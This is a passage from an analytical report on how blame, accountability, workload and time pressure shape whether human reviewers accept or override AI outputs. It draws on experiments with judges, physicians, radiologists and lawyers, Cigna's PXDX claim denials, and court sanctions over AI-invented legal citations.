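Reviewers in the same organisation can also answer to different audiences. In *Do the Right Thing*, Brown had staff at several advertising agencies judge 12 advertisements privately. They then saw research data and predicted how much consumers would like each one. When they were accountable, account and research staff, whose supervisors favour numbers, gave the research more weight, while creative staff, whose colleagues value empathy and personal judgement, gave it less. Brown calls this "policy bolstering",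 meaning that people favour their own constituency's preferred way of deciding.

If AI output has the same effect as research data, one accountability rule could make a finance team accept more wrong outputs and a clinical team override more correct ones. A company that looked only at its overall override rate might conclude that the rule had done nothing. However, accountable participants in Brown's study relied more on their own judgement when the research was a poor guide to what consumers liked. Accountability also made them more confident in their predictions, accurate or not, so a supervisor could not have used their confidence to tell who was right.

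### Choosing the second-best option on purpose

Tetlock's participants may not have noticed that they were conforming, but people also protect themselves knowingly. Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2018), in *C. Y. A*, define a defensive decision as one in which a manager thinks one option is best for the organisation but picks another that protects the manager personally. They asked 950 managers in a large German public administration how many of their ten most important decisions in the past year had a defensive component. The average was 2.5, with 80% of managers reporting at least one and 17% at least five.

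Artinger and colleagues consider these figures conservative because people tend to under-report such behaviour, even anonymously. However, the question opened with the statement that decisions in organisations are frequently defensive, which may have encouraged managers to report more. The figures also cover decisions of every kind, and none of the questions were about AI.

The managers' examples suggest what reviewers might be afraid of. Avoiding conflict with colleagues or subordinates came up in 35% of them, and giving in to pressure from superiors in 19%. One manager was fairly confident that an external applicant would do a better job, but hired the internal one because superiors wanted it. Most managers did not see legal consequences as an important reason. Managers whose teams dealt with failure constructively, instead of looking for someone to blame, reported fewer defensive decisions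 (a correlation of −0.31), although the survey cannot show which caused which.

Artinger and colleagues open with the example of a manager who has already decided what to do but hires a consulting firm to have a scapegoat if things go wrong. An AI recommendation already on the reviewer's screen could serve the same purpose.

### How unequal blame changes the decision to override

A short calculation shows how far blame can move a reviewer who is trying to avoid it. Let q be the probability, in her judgement, that the AI is wrong. Let F be the blame she expects for following wrong advice and O the blame she expects for overriding correct advice. Following the AI then costs her qF on average, and overriding it costs her (1 − q)O. Overriding is the safer choice for her when (1 − q)O is less than qF, that is, when

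q > O / (F + O)

If following wrong advice and overriding correct advice bring equal blame, a reviewer who wants to minimise blame overrides whenever she thinks the AI is more likely wrong than right. This 50% threshold also minimises the number of errors. If overriding correct advice brings three times the blame, she overrides only when she is more than 3/(1 + 3), or 75%, sure that the AI is wrong. If she is 60% sure, following the AI brings 0.6 units of blame on average and overriding it brings 1.2. She therefore accepts the output even though she believes it is probably wrong, and an observer would see this as automation bias.

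A threshold of 75% is right if a needless override does three times as much harm as an accepted error. It becomes a problem when the blame for each mistake is out of proportion to the harm it does.

The threshold depends only on the ratio of F to O, so an employer who doubles the penalty for every kind of mistake doesn't change it, though reviewers may then check more. Requiring a written reason only for overrides raises the threshold. If writing up an override adds a burden of k for the reviewer, whether or not she was right, the threshold becomes (O + k)/(F + O). With F and O both at 10 and k at 4, it rises from 50% to 70%.

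A high threshold for overriding the AI also gives a reviewer less reason to check. If she overrides only when she is more than 75% sure that the AI is wrong, and opening another record could make her at most 60% sure, then nothing in that record will change her decision. Opening it might even leave her worse off, because she would find it hard to explain a log showing that she saw contrary evidence and followed the AI anyway.

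McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model the same idea formally. In their model, a decision-maker suffers an extra personal loss for errors made by going against a recommendation. They prove that as this loss grows, people follow the recommendation more often and make worse decisions. In some settings, people who fear the extra loss do worse with recommendations than without them. Blame can have a large effect when the evidence is unclear but has none on someone who is certain of the answer.

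Their simplest example gives a rough idea of the damage. A judge and a machine each get a different random number between 0 and 1, and a defendant will offend if released whenever the two numbers add up to 1 or more. The machine recommends jail if its number is above one half. The judge sees only her own number and the recommendation. Alone, either of them would be wrong in one case out of four. The results below assume that both kinds of wrong decision do equal harm and that the same ratio of blame applies to both recommendations. They are given for 640 cases so that the counts are whole numbers.

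| When the judge overrides | Wrong recommendations accepted | Correct recommendations overridden | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 160 | 0 | 160 |
| Above 75% (O is three times F) | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Above 50% (equal blame) | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Above 25% (F is three times O) | 10 | 90 | 100 |

If a judge is blamed equally for accepting wrong advice and overriding correct advice, she and the machine together make half as many wrong decisions as either would alone. If overriding correct advice brings three times as much blame as accepting wrong advice, she accepts more than twice as many wrong recommendations as she would with equal blame, on the same evidence. If fear of blame stops her from ever overriding the machine, her own information doesn't affect the decision.

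### When following the machine is riskier

The last row of the table shows the reverse case, where following wrong advice brings three times as much blame as overriding correct advice. The reviewer then overrides once she thinks the AI has a 25% chance of being wrong. She lets through very few errors, but she overrides 90 correct recommendations and makes as many wrong decisions in total as the judge who is afraid to override.

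Fear of blame can make reviewers follow an AI too often or override it too often, depending on what it recommends. Suppose the AI labels a brain scan normal. A radiologist who agrees and misses a bleed may face a lawsuit, while one who disagrees and orders an unnecessary follow-up scan will probably hear nothing more about it. Fear of blame should therefore make her override normal results too often and follow abnormal ones too often, so she orders more follow-up scans than the evidence justifies. F and O also depend on the chance that anyone discovers the error, and patients rarely find out that a follow-up scan was unnecessary.

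People may also worry that relying on a machine makes them look incompetent. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) cites two experiments by Almog. In one, people disregarded AI recommendations because they were concerned about their image, even though nobody's opinion of them affected their pay. In the other, workers used AI less, and performed worse, when an evaluator could see how much they relied on it. So a supervisor who watches how often reviewers agree with the machine could cause needless overrides, even without threatening anyone.

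### Whom people blame after an error

F and O have to be measured, and several experiments have asked the public to assign blame in invented cases. The legal scholar Surden argues that judges have good reason not to override a risk score. If a judge releases a defendant whom the software rated dangerous, and the defendant commits a crime, critics can cite the recorded score. A judge who follows the score can use it to defend the decision.

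Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024), in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, tested this argument on about 2,800 Americans. In their story, a judge grants probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then kills a pedestrian. Some participants read that the judge decided alone. Others read that an algorithm, a probation officer or both had recommended either probation, which the judge accepted, or prison, which the judge rejected.

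Agreeing with the algorithm did not protect the judge from blame. Compared with a judge who had decided alone, participants put slightly more blame on a judge who had followed the algorithm (by 9% of the scale) and on one who had overridden it (by 6% of the scale). The difference between these two effects was not significant. Advice from a probation officer had similar effects. Participants did blame the algorithm when it had recommended probation, but they did not blame the judge any less as a result. In a second experiment with 1,423 people, neither agreeing nor disagreeing with the algorithm significantly changed how much blame the judge received.

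The second experiment also suggests that how much blame a reviewer receives depends on the audience. When the judge overrode the algorithm, participants with the most trust in experts blamed the judge about 33% more than those with the least. When the judge followed it, participants who thought the judge should have relied more on personal judgement assigned more blame. Ozer and colleagues urge caution about this second result because it was sensitive to their statistical assumptions.

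Doctors seem to risk more by overriding an AI system than by following it. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, recruited 2,000 American adults and analysed the answers of the 1,356 who passed their checks. Each participant read about a physician treating a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or five times that dose, the physician accepted or rejected its advice, and the treatment harmed the patient. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision.

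*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with American and German adults. It also included German physicians because German courts rely heavily on medical experts instead of juries. Higher ratings in the table mean less blame.

| Who rated the decision | Standard dose advised: accepted | Standard dose advised: rejected | Unusual dose advised: accepted | Unusual dose advised: rejected |
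|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,356 American adults (2020) | 5.77 | 3.87 | 5.09 | 4.55 |
| 1,202 American adults (2023) | 5.45 | 4.74 | 5.16 | 5.03 |
| 1,358 German adults (2023) | 5.24 | 4.73 | 4.80 | 4.94 |
| 248 German physicians (2023–24) | 6.03 | 5.31 | 6.07 | 5.79 |

All four groups judged a physician more harshly for rejecting standard advice than for accepting it. When the AI recommended the unusual dose, Tobia and colleagues' participants slightly preferred acceptance, and the later groups rated acceptance and rejection about the same. Rejecting the unusual dose gave the physician no clear advantage, even though it meant giving standard care, which one might expect to be the safe choice legally.

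These ratings allow a rough estimate of the override threshold, if the distance from a perfect 7 counts as blame. For standard advice in 2020, ratings fell 1.23 points short of 7 for following wrong advice and 3.13 points short for overriding correct advice, which puts the threshold at 72%. The later groups' ratings put it at 56% to 64%. For the unusual dose, the threshold is between 48% and 57% in all four groups, close to the neutral 50%. Points on a rating scale are not units of blame, so only the general pattern deserves any confidence. Unfortunately, blame discourages overrides most when the advice looks routine, which is also when a reviewer is least likely to notice that it is wrong.

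Tacconelli and colleagues present their American result as a successful replication. The pattern held, but the penalty for rejecting standard advice fell from 1.90 points to 0.71. Americans may have become less impressed by medical AI between 2020 and 2023, or the two samples may have differed in other ways.

Radiologists face a similar penalty when the AI finds something they missed. Bernstein and his co-workers asked more than 1,300 people to act as jurors in two invented malpractice cases (Brown University, *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, 2025). In one, a radiologist overlooked bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. Just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when the story mentioned no AI. Half did when the AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly three-quarters did when the AI had found it.

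Some participants also learned how often the AI's negative results are wrong. When both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleed, this information cut the share of participants siding with the patient from half to a third. Publishing error rates may therefore make it safer for radiologists to follow the AI. Bernstein argues that people are more forgiving towards radiologists who contradict an AI once they know that it makes mistakes, so publishing error rates may make it safer to override the AI too.

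In the drunk-driving and brain scan stories, the human always makes the same kind of mistake, releasing a dangerous man or missing a bleed. These experiments show how advice changes the blame for that mistake, but they don't test the opposite one, jailing someone for no good reason or treating a bleed that wasn't there. They therefore can't provide both F and O for any one recommendation. The chemotherapy experiments can, because harm followed whichever dose the physician chose.

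Radiologists may be able to reduce the penalty by reading the scan before they see the AI's result. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, a follow-up experiment by Bernstein's group, 282 people read about a radiologist who dismissed a correct AI warning of a brain bleed. When the radiologist had read the scan once, with the AI's result in view, 74.7% sided with the patient, compared with 52.9% when the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the result. The error and the harm were the same in both cases, but the radiologist who read the scan twice could show that the judgement was independent.

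Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, thinks the penalty already discourages radiologists from disagreeing with AI. "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you," Baird says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. Patients then undergo unnecessary tests, which cause them anxiety.

### Whether reviewers act on the blame they expect

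The judgments of hypothetical jurors can show how much blame a reviewer could reasonably expect, but not how reviewers respond to that prospect. A reviewer acts on her own beliefs about blame, which may be wrong, and she may care far more about her manager's opinion than a jury's. Most malpractice cases settle before trial anyway. The jurors know that the decision ended in harm, whereas a reviewer has to consider both how likely an error is and how much blame it would bring. Tobia and colleagues point out that a physician who is sure enough that the advice will hurt the patient should reject it despite the legal incentive to follow it.

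There is less evidence on behaviour. In a chest X-ray experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, radiologists accepted slightly more false alarms from the AI when its results were to stay on file. Bernstein and colleagues assume that agreeing with a recorded AI result is legally safe, which would explain this. But nobody in the experiment could be sued. And if the radiologists had mainly feared missing a disease, they should have been quick to override the AI when it wrongly called an image normal, but they were not.

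Ozer and colleagues report Albright's finding that when Kentucky's risk-assessment system recommended leniency in borderline cases, bail judges, whose careers were at stake, were about 50% more likely to be lenient. According to Almog and colleagues, this happened even when the underlying information about risk was the same. Albright's explanation is that judges expect less blame for a release that goes wrong if the system recommended leniency. Members of the public in Ozer and colleagues' experiments did not blame judges any less in such cases, so judges may be counting on protection they would not get. Fear of blame can also push reviewers toward caution. Ozer and colleagues mention a school therapist who told The New Yorker that he would be unlikely to contradict an AI system that rated a student as potentially suicidal, because he might be liable.

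The clearest evidence that people adjust which errors they make according to the consequences comes from professional tennis, where a machine reviews human decisions. From 2006, players could challenge a line call and have the Hawk-Eye camera system check it in front of the crowd. Correcting a ball wrongly called in usually settled the point. But when an official wrongly called a ball out, play had already stopped, so the umpire had to decide whether to award the point or replay it, which could start another argument.

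Almog and colleagues compared 109 men's matches played before the challenge system with 589 played under it. Mistaken "in" calls rose by 8.6 percentage points among balls that landed up to 20 mm outside the line, while mistaken "out" calls fell by 4.1 points among balls that landed up to 20 mm inside it. Total errors within 100 mm of the line did not change significantly. The officials had mainly replaced mistaken "out" calls, the more embarrassing kind, with mistaken "in" calls.

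Tournaments adopted Hawk-Eye at different times and not at random, so other differences between them could have contributed. But the officials also adjusted within a single match. After a public correction, their next close calls shifted away from the kind of mistake Hawk-Eye had just exposed, and the shift was stronger after a mistaken "out" call. A reviewer whose manager has just criticised her for a needless override might well respond similarly, by accepting the next doubtful output.

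## What a reviewer can check under workload and time pressure

Suppose a reviewer must process 400 AI outputs in a seven-hour day, which leaves 63 seconds for each. If a full check against independent records takes six minutes, checking all 400 would take 40 hours. In one day she can fully check at most 70 (17.5%), and only if she accepts the other 330 unread. If 2% of the outputs are wrong and a full check exposes an error 90% of the time, checking 70 at random will find about 1.3 of the day's eight errors (8 × 0.175 × 0.9).

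Holding a reviewer accountable could change how carefully she checks outputs and which ones she chooses to check, but it doesn't lengthen her working day, reduce the number of outputs or make the records quicker to consult.

| How she spends the seven hours | Full checks | Errors found (of 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Checks random outputs for six minutes each | 70 | 1.3 |
| Does the same, but never misses an error in an output she checks | 70 | 1.4 |
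| Takes eight minutes per check and catches 95% of the errors | 52 | 1.0 |
| Takes six minutes per check and one more to write a justification | 60 | 1.1 |
| Glances at all 400 for ten seconds each, then checks the most doubtful, which contain half of the errors | 58 | 3.6 |

Taking more care helps the reviewer find almost no additional errors, and if it slows her down, she finds fewer than before. This matters because the most common effect of accountability in the experiments that Aleksovska and colleagues reviewed was that people took longer to decide. Laboratory participants can usually spend longer on one decision without skipping another, but a reviewer with a daily quota can't. A worried reviewer might stay late, but an extra hour each day would allow only ten more checks, which would find one more error every five or six days.

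Choosing better which outputs to check makes a much bigger difference, at least if a reviewer really can spot half of the errors at a glance. It is less clear that accountability would improve that choice. Students in Tetlock and Boettger's study who expected to justify their predictions gave more weight to both useful and useless facts. A reviewer who fears blame might also check the outputs whose errors people could most easily trace back to her, which may not be the ones most likely to be wrong.

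### Divided attention and rare errors

The calculation assumes that the reviewer pays equal attention all day and has nothing else to do. In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that both experts and novices become complacent about automation when they have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention. The students in Skitka's flight task had to divide their attention this way, steering while they watched the gauges. If people neglect the automation to ration their attention, making them answerable for monitoring it may simply take attention away from another task.

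In their systematic review *Automation bias and verification complexity*, Lyell and Coiera (2017) found automation bias even when people had only one task, typically diagnosis, if the output was complicated to verify. They link the bias to cognitive load, the mental work a decision demands, and suggest reducing that load. But few of the studies they reviewed reported whether the bias was statistically significant compared with a control condition.

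One experiment does not fit this explanation. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, neither interruptions nor more complex tasks affected how often participants made omission and commission errors. A lighter workload may therefore not be enough to make people verify.

Rare errors are also harder to notice. People searching by eye tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets seldom appear. The reviewer in the example receives a wrong output about once every 52 minutes, and if she fully checks 70 outputs a day, chosen at random, she will find no errors on about one day in four. Nearly all her checks confirm that the AI was right, so checking comes to seem like a waste of time to her. An employer could make errors less rare by planting test errors.

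### Penalties and deadlines

Few experiments have varied both motivation and time. Haduong and Smith (2024) varied both in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, in which 302 people recruited online judged whether 24 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. For each review, participants gave an answer, saw an AI's advice and then made a final decision. The AI was right about exactly half of the reviews.

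Participants earned 50 cents for each correct decision. On eight of the reviews, they also lost 80 cents for each wrong decision. On another eight, they earned the 50 cents only if they decided within 30 seconds. Some participants saw only the AI's advice, some also saw the influential words highlighted, and some also saw an explanation written by ChatGPT. Haduong and Smith measured how often people switched from a wrong answer to correct advice, and how often they kept a correct answer despite wrong advice.

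| Explanation | Penalty: accepting good advice | Penalty: resisting bad advice | Time limit: accepting good advice | Time limit: resisting bad advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Little change | 6% worse | Little change | Worse |
| Highlighted words | Better | No change | Worse | Worse |
| Written by ChatGPT | 5% worse | 8% worse | Worse | Worse |

The time limit had its clearest effects on people who saw ChatGPT's explanations. Haduong and Smith did not correct their significance tests for the number of comparisons they made, so the smaller differences could easily be due to chance.

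The penalty made participants spend 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer considering the advice, but their accuracy barely changed. They probably had no useful way to use the extra time, since people can tell these genuine and fake reviews apart only about 55% of the time and participants had no records to consult. A reviewer with good evidence might use the extra time better. The penalty also differed from accountability because nobody asked participants to explain their answers.

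The time limit did harm even though it was loose. Participants took about 30 seconds per review without it and 20 with it, so they hurried more than they needed to. One of them wrote of the timed reviews, "I ended up relying on the AI's decision and just went with it." A visible timer might therefore reduce checking even where the quota is generous. No participant faced the penalty and the time limit together, so the experiment can't show whether a stronger motive helps people who are short of time.

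Experts also rely more on an AI when they are in a hurry. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 trained pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. Half of the images in each round had a time limit. The experts abandoned a correct estimate for a wrong one from the AI about 7% of the time. The time limit did not make this more frequent, but it made the resulting estimates less accurate because the experts gave the AI's figure more weight.

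The time limit made the experts' unaided estimates worse, and the AI's help reduced that harm. An expert who knows that her hurried estimate is unreliable therefore has good reason to give the AI more weight, although her final estimate will then be less accurate when the AI is wrong. Experts with more experience relied on the AI less, as did those who had been more confident when working alone.

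The finding about frequency is fairly weak. The 7% rate amounts to about 39 of the experiment's 560 pairs of estimates, divided between the timed and untimed images, so a moderate increase would be hard to detect. Earlier research was mixed. Rosbach and colleagues cite one study in which people relied more on automation under time pressure and another in which they relied less.

### When disagreeing takes extra work

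Extra work can discourage people from correcting an AI even when they have no deadline. In the emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues, having to type in a correction for each value they flagged made participants accept more wrong values but flag fewer correct ones. These changes roughly cancelled out, with participants who had to type being right 68% of the time and the others 66%. After statistical adjustment for differences between participants, accuracy was the same.

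The extra step made people more reluctant to disagree with the AI but did not make them less accurate overall. Based on the calculation about unequal blame, requiring a written reason only for overrides would probably have a similar effect.

The experiment also gives an idea of what people can catch in about a minute. Participants spent an average of 48 seconds on each of the seven tables that counted towards their results. How many errors they caught depended on the kind of error:

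| Kind of error | Share caught | Errors found if the reviewer looked briefly at all 400 outputs (of 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelt value, such as confused digits | 82% | 6.6 |
| Value from the wrong year or category | about 77% | 6.2 |
| Value that broke the rules for what counts | 31% | 2.5 |

At these rates, quickly looking at every output would find more errors than fully checking 70 random ones, even if every error were of the hardest kind. A reviewer would probably catch a smaller share of errors than the participants did, because four of the seven suggestions they saw were wrong, which gave them far more reason to be suspicious than someone who meets one error in 50.

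Quick looks also produce false alarms. One of the AI's suggestions was correct, but recognising this required knowing the difference between two ways of accounting for emissions from electricity, and only 21% of participants accepted it. If the reviewer in the example wrongly flagged 10% of her 392 correct outputs, she would have 39 false alarms to separate from a few real errors. Fully checking everything she had flagged would take more than four hours.

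Working more slowly did not clearly help, since time spent on the task had almost no correlation with accuracy. After adjusting for other differences, Beck and colleagues found that slower participants were somewhat more accurate and accepted fewer wrong values, but they also flagged more correct ones. The bonus may have failed because it was small, at 75 pence for the most accurate 10%, or because participants were already doing their best with the accounting rules they knew.

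### Less effort when the AI is confident

When an AI reports how confident it is, reviewers can use that to decide where to spend their effort. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) asked 1,501 people to judge 30 statements each as true or false, for 35 cents per correct answer and a chance to win $20. Participants saw an AI's estimate of how likely each statement was to be true, along with a link to a web search. They took an average of 47 seconds per statement, but spent about 40% less time when the AI rated a statement certain to be true than when it gave even odds.

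Participants overrode the AI too often, even though the behavior described above looks like the beginning of automation bias. When the AI put the chance that a statement was true below 33% or above 69%, they would have been right more often if they had agreed with it. The main reason they overrode it too much was that they overestimated the quality of their own information.

The reduced effort also did little harm. In a second experiment, people clicked the search link for about 42% of statements when they couldn't see the AI's assessment and 37% when they could. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that if people had judged only from the information they gathered themselves, searching less would have lowered their accuracy by 0.1 percentage points overall, and by 2.7 points on statements the AI was confident were false. Pressing these participants to work harder on the confident cases would have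 gained little.

Overall accuracy rose from 72.3% to 74.9% when people judged only the statements the AI was unsure about and the AI decided the rest. In a 2026 revision of the paper, Agarwal and colleagues estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer OpenAI model that could search the web, the best arrangement would send people 13.9% of the statements. The reviewer with 400 outputs a day would then have 56 to review and seven and a half minutes for each, which is enough for a full check.

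Those 56 outputs would contain between about a third and a half of the AI's errors. The researchers adjusted the AI's probabilities to match how often statements were actually true, so in the range where people take over, the AI is wrong between 31% and 50% of the time. That range covers 13.9% of statements, and Sol was wrong on 13.6% of all statements. A random selection of the same size would contain only about 14% of the errors. Even with the targeted selection, at least half of the errors would be in cases where the AI was confident and nobody looked. The true share is uncertain, because 12 of the 20 apparent errors that the researchers examined involved a wrong or ambiguous answer key.

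Many organisations can't let a system decide high-confidence cases alone, because the law or their own policy requires a person to approve each one. The reviewer then has to sign off on outputs she has no time to check.

### Claim denials at Cigna

Doctors at Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, seem to have been in this position. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported, based on internal Cigna documents, that the company's doctors had denied more than 300,000 payment requests over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The system behind the denials, called PXDX, compares each test or procedure with a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna accepts it and flags any mismatch, which does not require modern AI. Former employees said that doctors signed the denials in batches without opening the patient's file, and one said that signing 50 took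 about ten seconds.

At least one of these doctors could be identified, because her signature was on a patient's denial letter. According to ProPublica, she rejected 121,000 claims in two months. That would take about 40 hours at 1.2 seconds per claim, but 12,100 hours, or roughly six years of full-time work, at six minutes per claim. She could not have checked more than a small fraction of them, however accountable she felt.

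She also had little reason to expect questions about any particular denial. Cigna estimated in one document that only 5% of patients would appeal. The company did measure volume, and it sent its doctors a monthly scorecard of how many PXDX cases they had cleared. Nobody outside the company knows how many of the denials were wrong. One wrong denial was for a $350 blood test for vitamin D deficiency. Another Cigna doctor upheld it on appeal, and an independent reviewer overturned it seven months after the test.

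Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It also said that these reviews take place after treatment, so they don't deny anyone care. It declined to give further details.

Patients sued Cigna in 2023. In a 2025 court filing, the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)*, they say that Cigna's doctors used an algorithm to deny thousands of insurance claims without meaningful medical review. In March 2025, a federal judge in California dismissed the patients' legal claims for denied benefits, with permission to amend them, but let the lawsuit continue, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025).

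By 24 August 2026, the two sides had mostly finished producing documents, including nearly 2.1 million pages from Cigna, according to their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). They proposed a deadline of 29 October 2026 for the patients' request to represent a wider class. The court had earlier set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar class action about PXDX is under way in Connecticut.

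Cigna's doctors had more time for other decisions. A later investigation by the same two news organisations, reposted by PNHP, found that company dashboards from early 2022 listed four minutes for deciding whether to approve an expensive treatment in advance. Medical directors complained to a colleague that they couldn't do a good job in that time.

### Whether anyone has tested accountability at a realistic workload

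None of the seven experiments that varied accountability among people using automated systems also gave them a realistic volume of work over days or weeks. The simulated hospital and applicant dashboard tasks took 20 minutes at most. The radiologists in Bernstein and colleagues' study returned for several sessions, but their workload never changed. The forecasting tournament lasted ten months, but its participants had no machine output to review.

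Accountability might matter more at full workload, because a reviewer who has to leave most outputs unchecked has more to gain from choosing well which ones to check. Or its effect might wear off within a week or two, once she notices that nearly every check confirms the AI and that nobody asks her about the outputs she didn't check.

An experiment could separate these possibilities by giving some reviewers one minute per output and others six, requiring half of each group to justify their decisions, and keeping the error rate near 2% for a month. At 400 outputs a day, a reviewer with one minute for each would see about 160 errors in 20 working days. The students in Skitka's study had only 12 aid failures to catch.

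## Evidence from professionals who answer personally for their work

Participants in most of the accountability experiments had little to lose by accepting a wrong output. Lawyers, doctors and auditors can lose money, clients or a licence over a mistake, and they knew this long before AI systems began to help with their work. Their record gives some idea of how well accountability works outside the laboratory, though they were not randomly assigned to be accountable or not.

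### Invented court decisions

AI chatbots sometimes make up court decisions, with plausible names, dates and quotations. A lawyer who copies one into a court filing makes a commission error that is easy to avoid, because looking up a decision in a legal database takes a minute or two.

Lawyers also have strong reasons to check their work. In American federal courts, at least one lawyer must sign every filing. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, that lawyer certifies that, after a reasonable inquiry, the legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious case for changing it. Judges can punish lawyers who break the rule, but only as severely as needed to deter them and others from doing it again. English lawyers have a comparable duty not to mislead the court, and those who breach it may face action by their regulator or, in the worst cases, contempt proceedings. Lawyers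 on the other side are also paid to find mistakes.

Mata v. Avianca, a passenger's injury suit against an airline, made the problem famous. In 2023, the passenger's lawyers filed a brief that cited decisions ChatGPT had invented. The lawyer who had used ChatGPT was not admitted to practise in that court, so a colleague signed the brief, but he did not check the citations. When the judge ordered the lawyers to produce the decisions, they submitted text that ChatGPT had also invented. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

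The High Court of England and Wales considered two such cases together in Ayinde (2025). In the first, a barrister had cited five non-existent decisions in a claim against a London council. She denied using AI, but the court rejected her explanation of where the citations came from. In the second, 18 of the 45 authorities a solicitor cited did not exist. He had relied on research his client did with AI tools. The court referred both lawyers to their regulators and warned that guidance alone would not stop the misuse of AI.

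In Mata and the second English case, a lawyer who answered to the court had left the research to someone else. The same seems to have happened in Delaware, where a judge ruled in November 2026 on a brief from the year before, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. The judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two. The third, who represented his out-of-state colleagues before the court as local counsel, said he had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors.

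People who sign for someone else's work may feel less answerable for it, as players in Kirchkamp and Strobel's game did when they shared a decision. They may not even know that anyone used AI.

Other penalties in 2026 were heavier. A Canadian lawyer had to pay the Law Society of Ontario $31,150 in costs, the most any Canadian court or tribunal had ordered in such a case, according to an expert cited in Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026). In Massachusetts, a federal judge removed a lawyer from an insurance case after finding false citations in three of his filings, as Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports. The problem extends beyond citations to invented police testimony, which appeared in a filing described in The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction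 appeal*.

Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who did not check his filing properly even after learning that it contained quotations that did not exist. The decisions he cited were real, but his account of them was wrong. When he submitted a correction, he knew that the court was watching and which passages were wrong. He removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate account in place, which took less work than reading the decisions to find out what they said. He chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. The court ordered him to pay $2,500 personally.

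### Why a growing count does not measure checking

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of such cases. It contained 149 in June 2025 and 690 by mid-December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it had reached 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States, according to the software vendor Vaquill. The database grew by about three cases a day in the second half of 2025 and about five a day after that.

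It is tempting to conclude that sanctions don't work. The programmer Simon Willison hoped in 2023 that the publicity around the first case would "inoculate a lot of lawyers" against the same mistake. Two years later, Willison (2025), in *AI Hallucination Cases*, called this assumption naive. But the number of cases depends on much more than how well lawyers check:

Reported cases = F × e × m × d

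Here F is the number of filings prepared with AI, e is the share of their drafts that contain something invented, m is the share of those drafts that the person responsible files without catching the invention, and d is the share of those filings that a court notices and writes about. Sanctions are supposed to reduce m. We can't work out m from the number of cases, because nobody knows F or counts the false citations that lawyers remove before filing.

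Suppose lawyers prepare 100,000 filings with AI in one year. A tenth of the drafts contain an invented citation, lawyers miss a fifth of those drafts, and courts report a fifth of the ones lawyers miss. That makes 400 reported cases. The next year, lawyers prepare 400,000 filings with AI, and a tenth of the drafts still contain an invented citation. Lawyers now miss only a tenth of those drafts, and courts report a quarter of the ones they miss. The number of reported cases rises to 1,000, even though lawyers have halved the share of bad drafts they miss.

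Courts and opponents have probably become better at noticing false citations since 2023, and some have a financial reason to look. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that in October 2026 a New York judge ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his false citations. eDiscovery Today questions whether better detection explains the growth in cases, because it should also have turned up many more cases from 2023 and 2024. This is a reasonable argument that detection isn't the whole explanation, but it doesn't show how much of the growth comes from careless checking and how much from wider use of AI.

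Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, includes decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material. That party may be someone without a lawyer, who has no licence to lose. The database also includes some cases in which nobody confirmed the use of AI, and Charlotin says it does not track all fake citations or all use of AI in court.

The cases suggest why a threat of punishment might have a limited effect. Suppose a lawyer saves an hour worth $400 by not checking a brief, and sees a 1% chance of being punished for it. In purely selfish terms, checking is worthwhile only if the punishment would cost the lawyer more than $40,000. Most of the American penalties above were far smaller, although the damage to a lawyer's reputation may be worse than the fine. Making detection more likely would help as much as raising the penalty. If opponents checked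 every citation, even a small fine could make an hour of checking worthwhile.

### Clinicians who receive wrong advice

Court records include cases in which professionals missed an automated system's error, but not cases in which they caught one. Experiments on clinicians include both, because researchers decide which advice is wrong and see every answer.

The best-known example is *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. They rated each mammogram on BI-RADS, the standard breast-imaging scale, which helps doctors decide what to do next. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

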